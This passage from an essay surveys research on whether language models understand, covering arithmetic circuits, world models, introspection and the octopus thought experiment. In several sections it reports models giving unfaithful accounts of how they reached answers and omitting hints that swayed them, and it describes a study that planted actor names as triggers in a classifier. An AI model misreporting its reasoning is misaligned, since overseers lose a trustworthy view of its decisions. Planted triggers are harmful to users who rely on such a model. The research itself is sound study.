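Early in training, the network had memorised its examples and failed on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. The researchers disabled the circuit at different stages of training, and then disabled everything except the circuit. They found that the circuit had been forming gradually while the network still relied mostly on memorised answers. The training procedure penalised large weights, which eventually removed the memorised answers. Training had turned a network much like LOOK-UP into one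 much like EQUATION.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) looked for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model with about eight billion weights, rather than in a network that learns only one kind of sum. When asked "what month is six months after August?", Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and in later layers turns 14 into February. It does not go six steps round a circle of months, even though it represents the months in a circle.

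To show this, the researchers copied part of the internal state from the question about August into an unrelated sum. Llama then tended to answer 14, or occasionally 114, and never a month. When they copied the state from 6 + 8 into a question about months, Llama tended to answer "February".

Much of the adding takes place in 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the relevant part of one layer. Llama uses 16 of them for questions about months and 15 for questions about weekdays. Disabling all 28 reduced its accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the other neurons in that part of the layer reduced it only to 86%. The neurons work in groups, each of which handles a circle of a different size. On a circle of five, 14 lands in the same place as 4, 9 and 19, so the larger circles are needed to tell these numbers apart. Two of the neurons track only whether the sum is odd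 or even, and disabling them made Llama more likely to give an answer that was off by one.

Queloz and Beckmann write that this machinery can handle any kind of addition, but the evidence comes only from sums of numbers up to 100 and from counting forwards through months, weekdays and hours. Llama answered only 82% of the month questions correctly even when the step was a year or less, and it usually went wrong when the answer ran past December. It also could not do modular arithmetic when asked explicitly, although counting through the months is a form of modular arithmetic. The reuse does not seem to be limited to calendars. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found that three Llama models, the largest with eight billion weights, use shared circuits for written sums, computer code and word problems.

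### A classifier that read the cast list

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, set out to teach a model a shortcut instead of a general procedure. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, and planted actors' names in about 0.3% of the training reviews. One actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones.

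On new reviews with their original names, the classifier was right 77% of the time. When the researchers put the "bad" actor into positive reviews, its accuracy on them fell from 84% to 54%. With the "good" actor in negative reviews, accuracy fell from 70% to 33%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The cause was a short route through the network. An early layer retrieved information about the name, and a few components in late layers used it to push the output towards one verdict without drawing on the rest of the review. Copying the activity along this route into a run with a neutral name reproduced more than half of the effect.

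Because the researchers planted the clue, the study can't show how often ordinary models rely on such clues, but it does show how little it takes to create one. Queloz and Beckmann use the classifier as an example of reliable performance that rests on a shortcut, but 77% is hardly reliable. The classifier judged most of the original reviews correctly without either planted name, so it had also learnt something about how people praise and criticise films, although a planted name could override this.

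### The taxi model's map

The model trained on taxi routes through Manhattan made legal turns 99% of the time, but its map was full of invented roads, so it seemed to be a clear case of success without understanding. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain why the 99% score had not impressed them. Their example is a game in which players drop discs into a grid of seven columns, each with room for a thousand. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are seldom full.

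They therefore tested longer stretches of a journey. The model should accept the same continuations after two routes that end at the same corner, and it should distinguish between routes that end at different corners. They also forced the taxi to make detours. The model did badly, and they concluded that it was "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the most accurate of these models, which had learnt from random walks through the streets. They could identify the taxi's current corner from the model's internal state, with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the corners. To test whether the model used this information, they changed the represented position to a different corner one move from the destination. In 200 trials, the model chose the right move for the new corner 93% of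 the time. It never did so without the change, and did so 8% of the time when they inserted a random corner instead.

The model also represented the streets. The researchers activated the feature for one corner, supplied a move, and checked which corner's feature grew most. For 77% of the streets, this was the correct next corner, and for 93% the correct corner was among the top five. A separate feature pointed towards the destination like a compass. Without this feature, the model still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant places.

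The reconstructed map contained false roads because the model's signal for the current corner became weak on long rides. Training rides began about 9 moves from their destination, but the typical distance in the test used to reconstruct the map was 32. Because the model stores thousands of corners in overlapping directions, a wrong corner could become the most active when the signal was weak, and the model then made a turn that would have been legal there. That turn was usually legal at the true corner too, since corners with the same legal turns have similar representations. But 8.5% of the long rides included an illegal move. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct corner after every move, that share fell to 2.7%.

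The model therefore had a good map but sometimes tracked its position on it incorrectly. The repair worked less well on the detour test, however, where it raised success only from 63% to 72%. The finding also does not extend to the models that Vafa and colleagues trained on efficient routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify fewer than a fifth of the corners in those models, so the original verdict on them may well be right.

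The two papers also define having a map differently. For Vafa and colleagues, a model recovers the map if it produces all the legal routes and no others, and the taxi model still falls short of that. Beckmann and colleagues ask whether the model represents the corners and streets and uses them. A passenger needs the model to meet the first definition, but an engineer trying to fix the model needs to know whether it meets the second, because a model with no map needs different training from one that has a map but loses its place.

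### From three levels to four conditions

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how things are connected. In 2025 they distinguished three levels of understanding, each with its own kind of internal structure:

- Conceptual understanding connects the different appearances of one thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does.
- State-of-the-world understanding connects features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball, or keeps track of a changing situation such as an Othello board.
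- Principled understanding connects many facts through a procedure that generates them, as the circuit for modular addition does.

They were more doubtful that models could discover a new principle while working on a problem, citing weak results on the ARC puzzles. The leading models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 have since made that doubt out of date.

The three levels describe what a model contains, but not whether any of it produced a particular answer. Queloz and Beckmann proposed a definition in 2026 that addresses this. They call circuitry sound if its parts correspond to the parts and dependencies of the subject that matter for the task, and if it uses this correspondence well enough to give correct results over some range of cases. The correspondence must also be "non-accidental", which may make the model's history relevant again. On their definition, a model understands what it is doing in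 a given case if it has sound circuitry, the case activates that circuitry, the model applies it correctly, and the circuitry controls the output.

| Condition | How it can fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The model has no suitable circuitry | The taxi models trained on efficient routes seem to lack a usable map |
| Recruited | The circuitry stays inactive | Llama-3 has arithmetic rules that switch on only for certain ranges of numbers |
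| Correctly applied | The circuitry works on the wrong input | The taxi model uses a good map from the wrong corner |
| In control | Other mechanisms outweigh it | A planted actor's name overrides what a review says |

On this account, understanding is deep if the circuitry is accurate and general, and firm if the model reliably uses it. Depth and firmness can easily be confused by someone who only sees the answers, because patchy results may come from a shallow procedure that the model always uses or from an excellent one that it often fails to use.

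### What follows from a failure, a success or a crude rule

A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks understanding. For instance, Llama gives the wrong month when asked which month is twenty months after October. Feucht and colleagues transferred its internal state on such questions into ordinary sums, and 63% of the time it gave the correct total, which for this question is 30 because October is month 10. In those cases it had added correctly but failed to turn the total into a month. Queloz and Beckmann cite a study of models that were failing to balance brackets in computer code. Strengthening the models' more reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. A model may also fail because it has too little room to work through the problem, and letting it write out more reasoning can then help.

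They report something similar in logic. Some models contain a circuit that correctly identifies whether an argument's form is valid, but mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can outweigh it. For example, a model is more likely to accept "apples are edible fruits, so all apples are fruits" than "all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions". The two arguments are not perfectly matched, because one conclusion is about "all" apples and the other about "some". People show the same bias towards believable conclusions.

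The claim that models understand would be empty if hidden understanding could excuse every failure. Interventions prevent this by testing the proposed explanation. Beckmann and colleagues suggested that the taxi model had a map but lost its place on it. When they strengthened the model's representation of its position, it made fewer illegal moves. No such test has yet explained why GPT-4o rhymed "out" with "soft".

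A right answer proves little more than a wrong one. When the planted name matched the review's sentiment, the film classifier did better than on the original reviews, classifying 97% of the positive ones correctly. Anyone who tested it only on such reviews would have thought it excellent.

A crude part in a model's procedure also doesn't show that the model lacks understanding, because other parts may make up for it. Llama's two odd-or-even neurons belong to a procedure that adds correctly, because other neurons supply what they leave out. Claude similarly adds two-digit numbers by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit. If a pupil solves word problems by adding whenever the word "more" appears, a teacher may reasonably doubt that the pupil understands them. The pupil's rule is less crude than the two neurons, but it is bad because nothing corrects it when "more" appears in a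 subtraction problem.

A model also doesn't have to use the same circuit every time. Queloz and Beckmann cite a study that searched GPT-2 twenty times for small sets of connections that could perform a task without the rest of the network. The searches found several sets with little in common. In another study, researchers disabled a component that helped GPT-2 to supply the right name in a sentence, and components in later layers took over. If a familiar circuit is inactive, a different one may be doing the same job equally well, so a doctor can't rely on checking a single circuit.

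### How far the evidence reaches

Most of this evidence comes from small or older models. Even Llama-3.1-8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both from 2024, are several generations behind the leading models. Queloz and Beckmann reply that small models show what the transformer design makes possible, and that larger networks tend to generalise better, partly because they have room to learn procedures for rare tasks. This makes it plausible that the leading models contain sound circuitry, but it doesn't show which tasks they have it for. Larger models are also not always better. Of the taxi models trained on random walks, the larger one avoided illegal moves on 91.5% of the long rides, while one about a quarter as wide did so on 96.7%, although their maps were about equally good.

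Newer work examines models that write out their reasoning. Queloz and Beckmann report that Venhoff and colleagues (2026) broke such a model's reasoning into a few recurring moves, such as planning, checking and backtracking, and found the same patterns of activity in the base model, before its training in reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues then trained a simple program to choose the next move and steer the base model towards it, which closed most of the gap in performance between the two models. The base model could evidently make the moves but often failed to make them at the right time. This fits the four conditions well, since the later training would have improved how the model recruits its circuitry more than the circuitry itself. Companies also increasingly publish findings about internal features when they release a model, and these findings cover much larger systems.

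The tracing method is approximate as well. Lindsey and colleagues say that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes that capture only a small part of what the model does. Their graphs don't explain why attention draws on some earlier tokens rather than others, because the method takes those attention patterns as given. The preeclampsia case doesn't show that Claude usually diagnoses this way. The prompts that the method didn't explain might involve subtler procedures, or many shortcuts too entangled to show in a graph.

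Interventions also have limits, because they can push a network into states it never reaches by itself. Feucht and colleagues had to amplify their number features tenfold to steer Llama's answers, and suspected that these features alone could not fully override later processing. The evidence is most convincing where several methods agree, as they do for Llama's addition. The researchers transferred sums between tasks in both directions, disabled the neurons, and disabled everything around them, and all the results supported the same mechanism.

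### Whether the right structure is enough

Even if researchers could trace everything, a critic could still doubt that the structures they found amount to understanding. Beckmann and Queloz discuss one such objection, which they credit to an anonymous reviewer. A computer model of the climate contains jet streams, the fast winds high in the atmosphere, in the sense that an expert could pick them out from its numbers. Nobody would say that the climate model understands jet streams, so the critic asks why we should say that the Othello network understands the board.

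Simple probes can read the board from the network, which suggests that the network stores it in an orderly form. The directions that represent neighbouring squares lie close together and roughly reproduce the grid. Altering this representation of the board changes the network's moves.

The second answer is weaker than it looks, because Li's team found traces of a grid even with probes trained on random transformations of the moves, and nobody has shown that the network uses the arrangement. The third does not separate the two cases, because moving the jet stream in a climate model would change the model's weather too. A better reply is that the Othello network uses its representation of the board to choose a move, and that training shaped the representation because it helped with that task. No part of the climate model uses the jet stream to answer a question. But this reply relies on how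 the representation came about and what it is for, as well as on its structure.

The same point applies to a pocket calculator. It has circuitry that corresponds to the structure of addition, and that circuitry is active, correctly applied and in control whenever someone presses the keys. If the definition applies to it, the calculator understands addition. Queloz and Beckmann could answer that they define understanding only for AI models, but that would not explain why 28 of Llama's neurons count and a calculator's circuits don't. They could also accept the conclusion and point out that their definition always specifies a task, so the calculator would understand addition only with respect to adding.

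That position is consistent, but it gives the word a weaker meaning than most people want, since they would also expect someone who understands addition to be able to explain it. A language model can explain addition too, but the circuitry that produces the explanation is not necessarily the circuitry that did the sum.

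## Whether a model's account of its own answer matches how the answer was produced

A person can explain an answer by showing why it is right or by describing how they reached it, and may be good at the first but bad at the second. For example, a pupil who copied 36 + 59 = 95 from a neighbour may still be able to explain why the sum is right. An account of one's own answer is faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. Language models often give accounts that are not faithful.

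### Adding 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Two pathways work in parallel. One estimates the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives something near 92. The other finds only the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

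When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method schools teach. The researchers also traced the sum in this conversation and found the same pathways as before.

Claude's reply was false as a description of what had just happened inside the network, although one pathway did combine the 6 and the 9. It is still a good explanation of why the sum is 95. People often ask "How did you get that?" when they want a justification, so Claude may have given them what they usually want.

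Anthropic suggests that the mismatch comes from training. The model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but it had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such examples, so nothing forced its explanations to match its method. Anyone who believed Claude's account could mispredict its mistakes. A pupil who forgets to carry will answer 85 instead of 95, whereas a system with a reliable last digit and a poor estimate might answer 85 or 105.

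Some of Claude's accounts of how it reached an answer are faithful. When it worked out the square root of 0.64 in writing, the researchers found features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, its answer described a calculation, but they found no trace of it. Their tools capture only a fraction of what the model computes, so failing to find a trace is weaker evidence than finding one. But when they gave Claude a hint about the answer, they could see it working backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead to that answer.

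### Whether written reasoning mentions what changed the answer

Claude described its addition after it had answered. Reasoning that a model writes before answering is more likely to be faithful, because each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Something outside the written reasoning may still influence the answer. Researchers can plant such an influence and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

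*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models that anyone can download on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, such as an answer presented as somebody's opinion or placed in data attached to the question. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those with a hint. In those 10,276 runs, how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Acknowledgement was least common for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and to opinions (53.9%).

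A keyword count found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this to suggest that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress mention of it. Another possible explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. It is also hard to decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and on hints about opinions some of the methods agreed little more often than they would by chance.

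These tests work only on models that a hint can mislead. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out that hints now mislead models less often, so the tests are becoming less informative about the leading models. Unfaithful reasoning can also occur without hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for it on ordinary questions. One sign is that a model answers yes to two questions whose answers cannot both be yes, and gives a different argument for each. Reasoning models were unfaithful less often, but the problem remained.

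If reasoning explains an answer, it should change when the answer does. To test this, Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, asked eight models 200 factual questions and showed them documents containing wrong answers. Sometimes the model saw the document after giving its own answer. At other times it received instructions to rely on its own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors. In 71 cases the same model accepted the document's answer under one arrangement and rejected it under the other. The two pieces of reasoning in these cases had an average similarity of 0.784 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.817 for pairs that led to the same answer and 0.140 for pairs about unrelated questions.

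In one case the document described Tsutomu Seki as a politician. Both times, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled that he was a Japanese astronomer who helped discover a comet in 1965 and taught the guitar. It then accepted the document's description once and rejected it once.

This shows that much of what models write in such cases consists of facts they would have stated whatever they decided. It is weaker evidence that the reasons they gave were false. When Claude accepted the document, it remarked that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician, and when it rejected the document, it wrote that the claim did not fit what it knew. These reasons differ, but a comparison of whole texts gives little weight to one sentence. Jeripity Venkata also removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" before comparing the texts, and a model reporting which source it had trusted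 would have used exactly those phrases.

### Knowing what would change the answer

Suppose a bank says it refused someone a loan because their income was too low. If that is true, a high enough income would have changed the decision. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested whether seven models could identify changes to a question that would change their own answers. Each model answered a question, edited it to try to change its answer to one the researchers had specified, and then answered the edited version in a new conversation.

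In one problem, someone fills a box to 2 pounds with jelly beans, adds enough brownies to triple the weight, adds another 2 pounds of jelly beans, and finally adds enough gummy worms to double the weight. Llama 3.1 70B correctly gave the final weight as 16 pounds. Asked to edit the problem so that the answer would be 25, it changed the first 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22; 3.5 pounds would have made it 25. When given the edited problem as a new question, it answered 26. On mathematics problems like this one, models gave the intended answer to their own edited versions between 0% and 13% of the time, depending on the model. On film reviews, where the task was to turn a positive verdict into a negative one or the reverse, the edits succeeded between 42% and 99% of the time.

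Neither result is strong evidence about self-knowledge. The models had to answer the mathematics problems without writing out steps, and composing a problem with a given answer mostly takes arithmetic. Anyone can easily turn a kind review into a hostile one, even if they know nothing about the model that will judge it.

Asking a model for the smallest change that would alter its answer is a much better test than asking for any change, because the correct response depends on where that model's answer switches. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven models predict from age and education whether an American earned more than $50,000. They collected predictions for all 1,920 combinations, so they knew where each model's answer switched. When the models were asked for any change that would flip the answer, 97% of their suggestions worked,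 but only 36% worked when they were asked for the smallest one, because they usually changed too little.

Suggestions that worked were often uninformative because they were too extreme to show what smaller change would have been enough. In a similar task about house prices, OpenAI's o3 had to say what would make it predict a price above $1.5 million. In 46% of cases it proposed the largest house available, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet.

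Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. Among ten models, each doubling in size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the share of edits that changed the model's answer. But they used film reviews and pairs of sentences, and could not check whether a smaller edit would have been enough. In the stricter test on incomes, house prices and heart disease, more capable models did no better than others. Kalyvas and colleagues also found that when a model was asked to identify its reasons before editing, its edits looked more like the reasons people would pick out but were less faithful, because fewer of them changed the answer.

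The smallest-change test may be too strict, since few loan officers could name the exact income at which they would change their minds. Mayne, Kang and colleagues ask for less: an explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do next. In their experiment, a model judged, say, whether a patient had heart disease and explained its verdict. Five other models then predicted its verdict on a similar patient, with and without the explanation. If A₀ is their accuracy without it and A₁ their accuracy with it, the gain is

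(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

so that an improvement from 80% to 86% counts as 0.30, because the explanation removed 30% of the errors. For 18 models, including members of the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 families, the gain was between 11% and 37%. These explanations evidently carry real information about how the models decide.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, citing a principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men.

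They also replaced each explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer. The observers' gain was 1.7 to 4.3 points smaller with these explanations. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. So an outsider who saw a model's decision could have guessed most of the information in its explanation.

### Access to internal states

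The small remainder may come from what philosophers call privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that nobody else has. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. You know you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to go by your face or what you tell them.

Researchers test for such access in models by altering a model's internal state and asking the model whether it detects a change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes adding the representation of a known concept to the model's internal activity. When the concept was text in capital letters, one model reported an "overly intense, high-volume concept", according to *Agentic Large Language Models*. *Training Introspective Behavior* (Fonseca Rivera, 2025) reports that the best model succeeded about 20% of the time in these experiments, and that training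 raised a small model's accuracy from 0.4% to 85%.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a more exact version of this test. The researchers left the text unchanged but added activity representing a concept inside the model at one of ten positions in the text, then asked the model which position they had altered, if any. Three models named the right position 44%, 54% and 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. When the researchers instead added random activity of the same strength, accuracy fell below chance, so the models were not simply reacting to the size of the disturbance. One group of attention components in the middle layers influenced whether a model reported a change, and one or two components in a later layer helped select the position.

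These figures somewhat overstate the models' ability, because Zou and colleagues used the concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. With one way of labelling the positions, the Llama model correctly reported no change in only 13% of the runs without one. Critics also doubt that noticing a disturbance amounts to knowing one's own state. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites evidence that models cannot reliably tell a change to their internal activity from a manipulation of the text they receive. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change counts as access when the report depends on the change, doesn't rely on text the model has already written, and isn't a direct translation of the change into an answer. The last condition excludes mechanisms like a car's warning light, which turns a change straight into a signal. To test for this last condition,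 they reset the middle-layer components to their undisturbed state, which could suppress the report even when the later components still supplied the position.

A state can affect a model's behaviour without the model reporting it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers added a pattern that represents pain to a model. The pattern changed the model's behaviour, and the researchers could still detect it at the point where the answer formed. They could also train the model to name the pattern without error. But without that training, none of their ways of asking produced more reports than the control conditions did, except in one case, where the difference was 2.2 percentage points.

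A model that notices an implanted concept may still not know why it chose something. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) comes closer to testing for that knowledge. The researchers trained a model with 32 billion weights to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, such as a Gregor Samsa who is buying a washing machine. They randomly set how much each character cared about five features, such as price and noise, but never stated these preferences. In separate conversations, they asked the model how much each feature counted.

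Early in training, the model's choices followed the hidden preferences closely (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports matched its choices only weakly (0.25). Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. The researchers then compared which parts of the trained components mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The overlap was 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in those that didn't, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

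So a model can learn to decide well long before it can report how it decides, and once it reports accurately, the report and the decision can draw on the same source. Accurate reporting is far from general, however. In the same experiments, models with 4 and 8 billion weights chose well, but their reports ended up tending to be the opposite of their choices.

### How people misreport their reasons

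People are also unreliable at explaining their own choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour using shared ideas about plausible causes, and so explain it no better than an observer would. The results with swapped explanations suggest that language models do much the same, but with a small advantage over an observer.

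In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice the swap, and many explained a choice they hadn't made. Some mentioned details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

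Nobody concludes that these people failed to understand stockings or faces. But the experimenters had looked for situations in which people would explain themselves wrongly. Someone who adds 36 and 59 on paper and carries a 1 can usually report that accurately. The human evidence shows that people can understand a subject and still give some false accounts of their own reasoning, but it doesn't show how many false accounts are compatible with understanding.

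### From a false account to a lack of understanding

Language models often can't explain how they reached their answers, but for addition this doesn't show that they don't understand. Understanding addition means grasping something about numbers, which doesn't require knowing how one adds. A mathematician may have no idea what her brain does when she adds 6 and 9. Claude's talk of carrying shows that it can explain the schoolbook method, even though it used another. Queloz and Beckmann also consider certain inferences from one capacity to another unsafe for language models, including the familiar rule "if you can't explain it, you don't really understand it".

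Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, makes a stronger case for the critic. Epistemologists say that a belief is based on a reason if the person holds it because of that reason. A juror who convicts out of prejudice and then cites the fingerprints has a good reason for the verdict but didn't base the verdict on it. Chacón Sartori argues that understanding requires this link between an agent's explanation and what it does, and that language models lack it.

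His evidence comes from two tasks, making compiled programs run faster or otherwise better and choosing the settings for training a network. In the task where the causes of success were harder to observe, the models' actions succeeded more often than their explanations were right, by 31 percentage points. In the other, their explanations were right more often than their actions succeeded, by 30 points. The pattern may not be general, because there were only two tasks and the margin of error puts the difference between these gaps anywhere from 33 to 91 points. The experiments also compared the models' explanations with what happened in the programs and the training runs, which tests whether a model can explain a subject. Finding out what its actions were based on would require looking inside the model, as Atkinson and colleagues did, or varying the reason and observing what the model does.

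GPT-5.2's choice about the car is a better example for the critic, because the researchers did vary the circumstances. The principle it cited calls for going straight on in both cases, but the model swerved in one of them. The critic is asking only that the reasons a model gives affect what it does, which is fair to ask of anyone who claims to act on a principle. A model could meet this standard without knowing anything about its own circuitry.

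When Claude answers an addition problem in one word, its claim to have carried the 1 doesn't match how it produced the answer. The claim might be accurate when Claude writes out a long sum column by column, because the 1 it writes down is part of the input from which it computes the next digit. A researcher could test this by changing the 1 to a 2 and seeing whether the answer changes too.

A speaker can understand a reason even when it has no effect on what they do. Hypocrites usually understand the principles they preach, which is why we can hold them to what they have said. GPT-5.2 may have lacked consistency in that case rather than comprehension. The critic's argument would be much stronger against a system whose stated reasons never guided anything it did, because its talk of reasons would be hard to distinguish from recitation. Current models are not like that, because their explanations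 do help observers predict what they do.

An unfaithful explanation can do harm even when the model understands its subject. If a model cites a patient's liver enzymes to explain a diagnosis it based on her blood pressure, a doctor checking the diagnosis will repeat the wrong test.

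## Whether meaning and understanding need the right causal history

The history of a model's answer includes the model's training and the people who wrote the training text. This history could bear on understanding in three ways. It could be evidence about whether the model understands, since a correct answer is less impressive if the model had seen the question before. It could be a cause of understanding, since training built the internal organisation that now produces the answers. Or it could be part of what understanding is, so that a system with a different history would not understand even if it were now exactly the same inside.

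Test contamination, where questions from a test or close copies of them appear in the training data, is the standard case of using a model's history as evidence. OpenAI's GPT-4 was trained mostly on text written before September 2021. In March 2023 the engineer Horace He reported that it solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on Codeforces, a programming contest site, and none of ten recent ones. Millière and Buckner give the milder example that a model's plausible chess moves are less impressive once we know that its training data contain thousands of recorded games. In both cases the history only helps us guess what is in the model now. If researchers could read from GPT-4's weights exactly how it solved the old problems, they would no longer need to know what it had trained on.

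The claim that a model's history causes its abilities and organisation is just as uncontroversial. The small network that learnt to add on a 113-hour clock has its circuit partly because training penalised large weights, but the circuit would add equally well if somebody had typed in the same weights by hand. Defenders of the ability and organisation accounts can accept this, and disagree with the history account only about whether history is part of what meaning and understanding are.

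That disagreement affects how we should judge models trained on text that other models have written. Chen and colleagues point out that this common practice can improve performance while weakening the link to the real world. If history is only a cause of understanding, a model that does better across the board is simply better, but if history is a constituent of understanding, we have to ask whether the model understands less even though it can do more.

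### The octopus on the cable

The best-known argument that a training history can rule out understanding comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), a 2020 paper by Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller. In its thought experiment, two English-speaking castaways on separate islands send each other messages along an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at spotting patterns and learns to predict how one castaway will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying in that castaway's place.

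The octopus manages small talk. When the remaining castaway describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it congratulates her and she notices nothing wrong. Then she writes that a bear is chasing her and she has only some sticks, and asks what to do. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, and Bender and Koller expect it to fail. Their argument is roughly as follows.

1. Understanding an utterance means working out what the speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language.
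2. The octopus receives only form, meaning the signals themselves and the patterns they occur in.
3. Form alone doesn't settle what the signals are about.
4. The octopus therefore can't learn what they mean, however well it predicts them.
5. A language model that trains only on text is in the same position, so it can't learn what its words mean either.

The bear example is the weakest part of the story. Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 the castaway's question and got no useful answer, but current models give sensible advice. These models learned from internet text, which contains a great deal about bears and sticks, whereas the octopus had only two people's messages. This doesn't refute the argument, because if its premises are true, the octopus wouldn't understand even if it replied perfectly.

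Premise 5 no longer applies to most leading models, which also learn from pictures. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, doubt that this makes the crucial difference. They imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does over a lifetime, and a network that learns from millions of these recordings to predict the next few seconds of experience. The network would have far more information about the world than a text model, but it too would have received only recordings. If even this network is cut off from the world, adding pictures to a language model can't be what connects the model to it. But if a network can be connected to the world through recordings alone, it is no longer obvious that the octopus is cut off.

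Premise 3 is partly right, because patterns in text mirror patterns in the world to some extent. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite an experiment in which GPT-3 was given a few colour names paired with the numbers that computers use to display those colours, and then did well at supplying the numbers for other colours. It must already have learned from text how colours are related. But knowing how things are related doesn't always settle which things they are. Someone who knew only how the points of the compass are arranged could swap north with south and east with west without changing any of the relations between them.

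Richer patterns leave less room for such swaps. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, points out that researchers have matched words in different languages by the shape of each language's vector space, without any translated pairs. This result is striking, but it connects one set of representations with another and doesn't connect either with the world.

### Words that arrive with a past

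Another reply is to dispute premise 2. Externalist philosophers hold that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. If they are right, a model receives words that people have already used to talk about things, rather than bare form.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, start from a contrast that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Ants at a picnic happen to leave tracks in the sand that look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and Luke sends you the same sentence in a text message. Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved this, whereas the ants have said nothing. Luke still refers to Peano even though he knows of him only from a one-sentence article that made the same mistake, so that what he believes about Peano fits Gödel instead. Saul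 Kripke's explanation of such cases is that somebody first gave Peano the name and other people passed it on, in a chain that leads to Luke.

Putnam made a similar argument about words for substances. He imagined a Twin Earth whose rivers contain a liquid just like water but with a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but the word referred to a different liquid on each planet because each group had learnt it around its own planet's liquid.

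Tyler Burge extended the argument to a community's conventions. In his example, a man tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis affects only joints. If his community had used "arthritis" more broadly, he could have been right while in exactly the same internal state, because the word would have meant something else. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) conclude in *Technohybridism* that, on this view, many of the facts that bear on meaning are social, and that a technology that takes part in a community's use of language can change them. They cite an estimate that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024.

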